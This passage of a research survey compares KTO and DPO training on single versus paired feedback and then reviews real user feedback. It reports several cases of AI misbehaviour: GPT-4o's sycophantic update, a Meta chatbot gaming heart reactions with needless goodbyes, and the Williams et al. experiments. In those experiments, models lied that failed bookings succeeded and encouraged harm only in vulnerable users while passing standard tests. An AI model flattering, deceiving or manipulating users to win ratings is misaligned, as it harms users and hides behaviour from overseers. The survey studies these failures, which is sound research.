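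In the Qwen data, good function labels outnumbered bad ones by about 2.5 to 1. Raising the weight on failing programs to 2.5, roughly as the class-weight rule recommends, cut the LiveCodeBench score from 12.7% to 4.9%. The researchers suggest that the ratio reflected the model's actual success rate, in which case it needed no correction.

### Translation and query recommendation

*Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (Vo, Nguyen and Ha, 2026) compares DPO and KTO on the same data. Hán-Nôm is a historical Vietnamese script based on Chinese characters. Each of the 2,362 manuscript pages in the training set had one good example and one bad example, so the classes were equal in size. The good example was a translation that people had checked, and the bad example was a copy altered to have omissions, mistranslations or weaker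 style.

DPO narrowly beat KTO on all ten measures of translation quality. Its BLEU-4 score, which counts four-word sequences shared with the reference translation, was 0.654, compared with 0.646 for KTO and 0.509 for SFT alone. Vo and colleagues call the differences trends and do not claim statistical significance. Some altered copies changed little more than a synonym or the word order, so "worse than the original" describes them more accurately than "bad". The batch size of one may also have hurt KTO, because it is too small to estimate KTO's usual reference point.

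In query recommendation, an assistant suggests what the user might ask next. In *ToolRec*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on logs from the assistant on OPPO phones. They labeled a list of suggestions good if the user clicked any of them and bad otherwise, but don't report the ratio of good to bad lists. They left out DPO because the logs rarely contain both a good and a bad list for the same input, although they cite an earlier system that applied DPO to clicks.

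In a week-long live test, users clicked on 30.95% of suggestions from the original model, 30.98% after SFT and 31.67% after KTO. With more than a million clicks per group, KTO's gain is too large to be sampling error. But KTO's click rate was only 30.51% in a separate test the following week, so results from different weeks are not comparable. Suggestions also became slightly less relevant after KTO, falling from 97.1% to 95.6% when a language model scored 1,000 of them for relevance.

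Luo and colleagues raised the click rate further, to 31.98%, by weighting individual examples. They gave more weight to missing clicks from users who normally clicked a lot and to clicks from users who rarely did. They also gave more weight to clicks on suggestions that trigger a phone function, such as clearing storage, and ignored missing clicks on those suggestions. This shows that KTO can learn from clicks and that weighting and filtering them helps, but not whether DPO would have done worse.

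### Diffusion models for text and images

Jindal and colleagues applied KTO to the diffusion language model LLaDA. They didn't run DPO on the same data either, although they could have, because their labels came from splitting the pairs in two public datasets. The closest paired comparison was LLaDA-1.5, which was trained on about 350,000 other pairs with a loss like DPO's. On the smaller dataset, the KTO model won 65.9% of comparisons with the original LLaDA, and LLaDA-1.5 won 57.2%. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 62.3% and 60.3%, a gap that could easily be chance. The test prompts came from the same datasets as KTO's training examples, which could explain much of the gap on the smaller dataset.

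Regardless of these scores, KTO needs about half as much memory as DPO for a batch of the same nominal size, because it handles one response at a time while DPO has to process both members of a pair together. This saving matters most for diffusion language models, whose probability estimates take a lot of computation.

Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, adapted KTO to the image generator Stable Diffusion. They used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people choose between two images for the same prompt. They counted an image as good if it won at least one comparison, which gave 237,530 good images and 690,538 bad ones, or about 1:2.9. They drew 80% of the training examples from the good images, for an effective ratio of 4:1, so each good image came up nearly 12 times as often as each bad one. This ratio is well above the range of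 1:1 to 1.5:1 that KTO's designers recommend for language models.

Human judges preferred the KTO model's images to those of Diffusion-DPO, a released model trained on the same kind of data, in 69% of comparisons. The user study collected 300 responses. Even if only a third concerned this comparison, the margin of error would be about nine points and KTO's lead would still be clear.

Automatic scorers gave mixed results. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, the KTO image scored higher 78.4% of the time with ImageReward and 61.8% with PickScore, but only 51.6% with HPS v2. Li and colleagues also trained DPO themselves on a later version of Stable Diffusion. In that comparison, the KTO image scored higher than the DPO image 67.4% of the time with PickScore, but only 44.8% with HPS v2.

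### Extra data or a different loss

| Study | Source of labels | Good to bad | Same data for DPO? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function-level study | Supplied tests | Not reported for whole programs | No, only problems with both labels | Near tie |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tests by GPT-4 | Not reported | No, surplus programs dropped | KTO ahead by 1.5 points on average |
| Liu and colleagues | The model's own tests | At least 1:1 | No, KTO also kept good programs without a partner | Tie with DSTC, DPO ahead without it |
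| Vo and colleagues | Checked translations and altered copies | 1:1 | Yes | DPO slightly ahead |
| Luo and colleagues | Clicks | Not reported | No DPO run | KTO ahead of SFT |
| Jindal and colleagues | Split pairs | 1:1 | No, the rival used other pairs | KTO ahead |
| Li and colleagues | Votes between images | 1:2.9, sampled at 4:1 | Same dataset | KTO ahead with human judges |

Extra training data does not explain which comparisons KTO won. In the function-level study, KTO trained on about twice as many programs as DPO and roughly tied with it. In image generation, human judges preferred KTO's results even though it had no data that pairing would have discarded. The advantage that Zhang and colleagues found could come from the extra data or from the training method itself.

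The most direct evidence about the loss comes from ablations that held the data fixed. Li and colleagues tried DPO's logarithmic curve on the same single labels and got lower PickScores than with KTO's curve. Jindal and colleagues found that removing the reference point lowered the win rate by 5.3 to 9.3 points. Both results suggest that parts of KTO's design help with single labels, but neither group compared KTO with a well-tuned DPO model.

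Small task-specific papers rarely tune KTO and DPO equally. Li and colleagues chose KTO's sampling ratio, utility curve and β by PickScore on the HPS v2 prompts, then reported PickScore on the same prompts as one of their results against a released DPO model. Vo and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods, which may suit DPO better.

When a test supplies the labels, a developer can also recover many of the lost pairs by sampling more answers, which takes more computation but no extra human labelling. This does not work when the labels come from clicks, because a new answer has no label until a user sees it.

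## Feedback from real users and deployed products

Few of the labels in the experiments so far came from people simply using a product. Several groups have trained models on reactions from real users, some with single labels and others with pairs. None tried both on the same feedback, so their work is more useful for understanding the labels than for choosing a loss.

### How many people rate answers

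In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a programming assistant that Google provides to its own developers. Over nine weeks, 372 regular users sent it about 36,000 messages and clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of its replies, or 0.6%. Only 2% of conversations contained any rating. At that rate, collecting 10,000 ratings takes about 1.8 million replies, which is easy for a popular chatbot but not for a small product.

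Other products get even fewer ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart (a "love" reaction). *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020) reports that users of a commercial search engine gave explicit feedback on fewer than one in 100,000 of the answers they saw.

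Asking users for a score at the end of a conversation produces more ratings, but vaguer ones. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) describes a chatbot competition in which users rated a little under half of the conversations. Each score covered a whole conversation, and the scores did not correlate with the praise or criticism that users expressed during it.

It is less clear who gives the ratings. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 for a study of people who send feedback. More than three quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. The researchers recruited through technical forums, social media and a paid survey site, which may partly explain the skew.

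At the time, ChatGPT also collected comparisons by asking users who requested a new answer whether it was better than the first, worse or about the same. A product can therefore collect pairs from ordinary users, although these came mostly from users who were unhappy with the first answer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) simulated about 20,000 side-by-side comparisons by 400 synthetic users. Removing the inattentive users generally improved DPO, though the gain varied between set-ups.

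### More complaints than praise

Users also react in writing, with replies such as "thank you" or "that's wrong", and a language model can search chat logs for them. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) did this with LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains one million conversations with 25 chatbots. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used WildChat, which contains logs from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their conversations. Nam and colleagues searched the Google logs for positive and negative sentiment.

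| Source | Counted by | Positive | Negative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, 101 reactions | Hand | 9 | 92 | 1:10 |
| LMSYS, about 174,000 reactions | Mixtral | About 6% | About 94% | 1:15 |
| WildChat, conversations | GPT-4 | 5,447 | 13,582 | 1:2.5 |
| WildChat, messages | GPT-4 | 8,186 | 27,711 | 1:3.4 |
| Google's assistant, messages | Gemini | About 1% | About 7% | 1:7 |

Complaints outnumber praise in every count, but the ratio varies by a factor of six. The total amount of feedback is just as uncertain. GPT-4 found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations. But Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotated 34 random WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. They counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback,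 which partly explains the gap. Automatic detection also misses a lot of feedback. Their GPT-4o-mini detector found only 36% of the feedback in fully annotated conversations, and 61% of what it flagged was correct.

These choices affect KTO's class weights. To balance the two classes, a developer would weight good examples at 2.5 using one of these counts and at 15 using another. Don-Yehiya and colleagues observe that correcting a chatbot helps the user get a better answer, while thanking it has little practical use. The right weight depends on how many satisfied users stay silent for this reason, which a developer can't tell from the logs.

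Explicit negative labels can also be the scarce ones, as they were for the system described in *Shape Your Feed* (2026), which recommends content in response to users' requests. When there was no direct user feedback, its designers had a group of language models compare items, and they trained on the resulting pairs with repeated rounds of DPO. A developer using KTO might instead have changed the class weights to compensate for the shortage.

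### What complaints and compliments refer to

A thumbs-down does not record whether an answer was wrong, slow, a refusal or just not to the user's taste. Written complaints are more informative. In WildChat, Shi and colleagues found that most dissatisfaction concerned factual errors or requests for a revision, and much less concerned style. Refusals explain little of the dissatisfaction. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses in both sets of logs and were about as common among responses that drew complaints as among the rest.

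Many complaints are about what one user wanted. For example, someone asks for a pasta recipe, gets one, and then says it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a Gemini model to classify whether each complaint should apply to everyone who makes the same request. It classified only 47.9% of them that way, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications.

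KTO would treat the original recipe as undesirable for everyone. The resulting errors mostly turn acceptable answers into bad examples, and single labels can't balance out such one-sided errors. Switching to pairs does not solve the problem either. If a developer pairs the first recipe with a vegan one written in response to the complaint, DPO learns to prefer vegan recipes for people who never asked for them.

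Praise can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than random prompts. In LMSYS, they saw users praising a model for complying with harmful requests, often to encourage it to continue. A method that reinforces praised answers would make this compliance more likely. Even an honest rating measures only the user's impression. Nam and colleagues point out that users may dislike a correct answer they don't understand or like one that is subtly wrong.

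### Training on reactions from chat logs

The main studies that trained on real users' reactions used them in quite different ways.

| Study | Good examples | Bad examples | Training | Was the other kind tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) | Praised answers | Answers that users called wrong | SFT, then KTO on single labels | No DPO |
| Liu and colleagues | Praised answers | Answers that drew complaints | KTO on single labels | No DPO |
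| Shi and colleagues | Answers written to suit the user's stated wishes | Answers that drew complaints, or the model's ordinary answers | SFT, then DPO on pairs | No KTO |
| Han and colleagues | Messages with a heart | Messages without one | Reward model on single labels, then reinforcement learning | No pairs of user reactions |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues first fine-tuned the base Mistral-7B model on 8,448 answers that users had praised. They then trained it with KTO, using only some of the answers that drew complaints to reduce the imbalance. They chose KTO because the good and bad answers did not share prompts, but they note that DPO might be possible when a user rephrases a request and gets a second answer.

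Three automatic judges compared each trained model's answers with those of raw Mistral. The model fine-tuned on random conversations won 64%, 68% and 75% of comparisons. Fine-tuning on praised conversations instead raised these figures to 70%, 72% and 78%, and adding KTO raised them to 74%, 75% and 79%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to chat, which a model can do from almost any reasonable conversations. Choosing praised conversations added 3 to 6 points, and KTO added another 1 to 4, though the KTO gain has no error ranges.

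Liu and colleagues got mixed results with KTO on MT-Bench and on WildBench, a harder set of tasks from real users. The last row of the table is for SFT on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to random WildChat prompts.

| Training | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on LMSYS reactions | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
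| KTO on WildChat reactions | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| SFT on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |

KTO improved Mistral, which started as a poor chatbot, but it barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench scores and lowered its WildBench scores. GPT-4o-mini is stronger than most of the chatbots in the logs, so the SFT result doesn't fairly measure the value of feedback. The result does suggest that a developer with access to a better model may gain more by imitating it than by learning from reactions to a worse one. Liu and colleagues could also have used DPO, since they had a rewritten answer for each answer that drew a complaint, but they used the rewritten answers only for SFT.

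Shi and colleagues built preference pairs from user feedback. GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want, then wrote a new answer with that summary as an instruction. The new answer became the preferred one, and the answer the user had complained about became the rejected one. In a second version, the model being trained wrote both answers, one with the summary and one without. The researchers trained three instruction-tuned models on these pairs and, for comparison, on pairs built from UltraFeedback's prompts. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, the models trained on user feedback scored 1.3 to 4.3 points higher in five of six comparisons and 1.2 points lower in the other.

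It is hard to tell how much of this came from the users' feedback, because WildChat's prompts also differ from UltraFeedback's and could be better training material even without any complaints. A useful control would be to have GPT-4 answer the same WildChat prompts without the feedback. Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison with GPT-4o-mini but did not train a model on the answers. A reward model scored the answer written with the feedback higher in only 19% of cases when it was given just the user's first request, and in 48% when it was also given the feedback.

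### Whether automatic judges notice the improvement

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argue that such results are partly due to the judges. They had a large Gemini model and the small Qwen3-8B revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. On 1,000 real cases, the complaint raised the share of revisions that fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. They then selected the cases in which only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger Gemini model which revision was better. It picked the fixed one in 34% of these cases for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's.

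The figures for real conversations are fairly weak evidence, because another language model judged whether each problem was fixed, and it agreed poorly with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge was much more reliable on answers with errors the researchers had deliberately added, with a kappa of 0.81. On those answers, feedback raised Gemini's success rate from 86% to 96% and Qwen's from 43% to 78%. However, the judge picked the fixed revision only 55% of the time for Gemini, compared with 81% for Qwen.

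If judges often miss what users complained about, a benchmark score can understate the value of user feedback for both KTO and DPO. It could also favour whichever method produces the more polished style. A comparison of the two on real feedback would be more convincing if the people who gave the feedback, or others with the same needs, judged the results.

### Hearts as a reward

Han and colleagues tested their models on real users. They trained a classifier to predict whether a message from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart. They counted every message without one as a negative example, although a missing heart may only mean that the user didn't bother to react. Because hearts were rare, they raised the share of messages with hearts to 10% in the training set of one million examples.

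This labelling would be a serious problem for KTO at its default weights. Even if a certain kind of reply gets hearts at ten times the average rate, 99% of those replies get none and would be labelled bad, so KTO would make that kind of reply less likely. For KTO to favour replies with above-average heart rates, good examples would need a weight of about 999 in the original data, or 9 in the enriched sample. The classifier avoids the problem because reinforcement learning can use its predicted probabilities to rank replies, even if they are all low.

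Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts best predicted whether a new user would stay. A 10-percentage-point rise in a user's first-day rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The same rise in thumbs-down was associated with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, so they don't show that earning more hearts would make people stay.

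They combined the heart classifier with two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, which they trained on paired judgements from paid annotators. They then tested three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
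| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is an increase from about 1,000 to 1,280 hearts per million replies. The smaller gain is much less certain, with a 95% interval from under 1% to about 19%. The replies became more cheerful, and the biggest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat. Replies from both models trained for hearts also contained about half as many follow-up questions, and those from the model with the higher weight sometimes included repeated goodbyes to users who weren't leaving.

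The classifier had looked very reliable beforehand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. But none of those versions had been trained to raise its score, so the test could not show what such training would do. The classifier also tended to score justified refusals low, because users rarely give a heart to a model that refuses their request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract this.

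### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public problem with user ratings. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals. The sycophantic update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including ones to memory and the use of newer data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It describes the effect of the thumbs data as likely but has not published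 a version of the update trained without that signal, so how much the thumbs data contributed is unknown.

The checks before release also relied on user approval. OpenAI tested the model with a small group of users and looked at measures such as thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and amount of use. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model. If people enjoy flattery, it will look like an improvement in a test based on their approval, so the test isn't an independent check on training that uses the same ratings.

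OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later decided to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user tests look good.

### Manipulating the users who can be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a more extreme version of this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model scored its replies as those users might. They labelled the highest-scoring conversations good and the lowest-scoring ones bad, trained the model on them with KTO, and repeated the process with the new model.

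Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Admitting the failure tended to get a bad rating, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, simulated users talked about temptations such as drugs, gambling or violence, and the model learned to give encouragement to the users who would approve of it.

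The researchers then made only 2% of the users in this second setting vulnerable. The model learned to encourage those users while still giving everyone else suitable advice. It could tell them apart because each conversation included a description of the user's background and character. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change from the original model, presumably because the test prompts lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour.

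Mixing in safety data did little to stop the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their settings was unrealistic. The experiments are good evidence that a model can learn during training to find and exploit a weakness in the ratings when one exists, but they don't show how many real users would reward such behaviour.

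### Which problems come from single labels

Most of this harm would probably occur with pairs too. If a user likes flattery, the flattering answer gets a thumbs-up when shown alone and wins when shown beside a franker one. OpenAI's user tests included side-by-side choices, which apparently didn't reveal a problem either. Both KTO and DPO would teach the model to flatter, but KTO could make it flatter more strongly if most but not all users approve, because KTO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens.

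Williams and colleagues also expect the manipulation to appear with any training method, because the feedback causes it. They did not test DPO, but they got similar results, more slowly and less reliably, with a method that only imitates the best-rated conversations and so uses neither bad examples nor KTO's loss.

The result with 2% of users makes sense under either loss. Suppose the vulnerable users always approve of a harmful reply and everyone else always disapproves. If the model could not tell them apart, only 2% of the labels on that reply would be good, far below KTO's default threshold of 50%, and training would suppress it. But when the prompt reveals who is vulnerable, all the labels on the harmful reply to those users are good, so KTO makes the reply more likely for them alone. DPO would also favor the harmful reply for those users, because the reply would win every pair they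 judge, whatever the other 98% prefer.

The goodbyes from Meta's chatbot are different, and may well come from the use of single labels. Users tend to give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, probably in part because of their timing rather than their wording. This is a form of prompt mismatch, since the good labels come disproportionately from the ends of conversations. A user choosing between two replies in the middle of a conversation would probably reject one that said an unnecessary goodbye. A separate baseline for each prompt, as in DRO-V, could also remove much of the effect while still using single labels.
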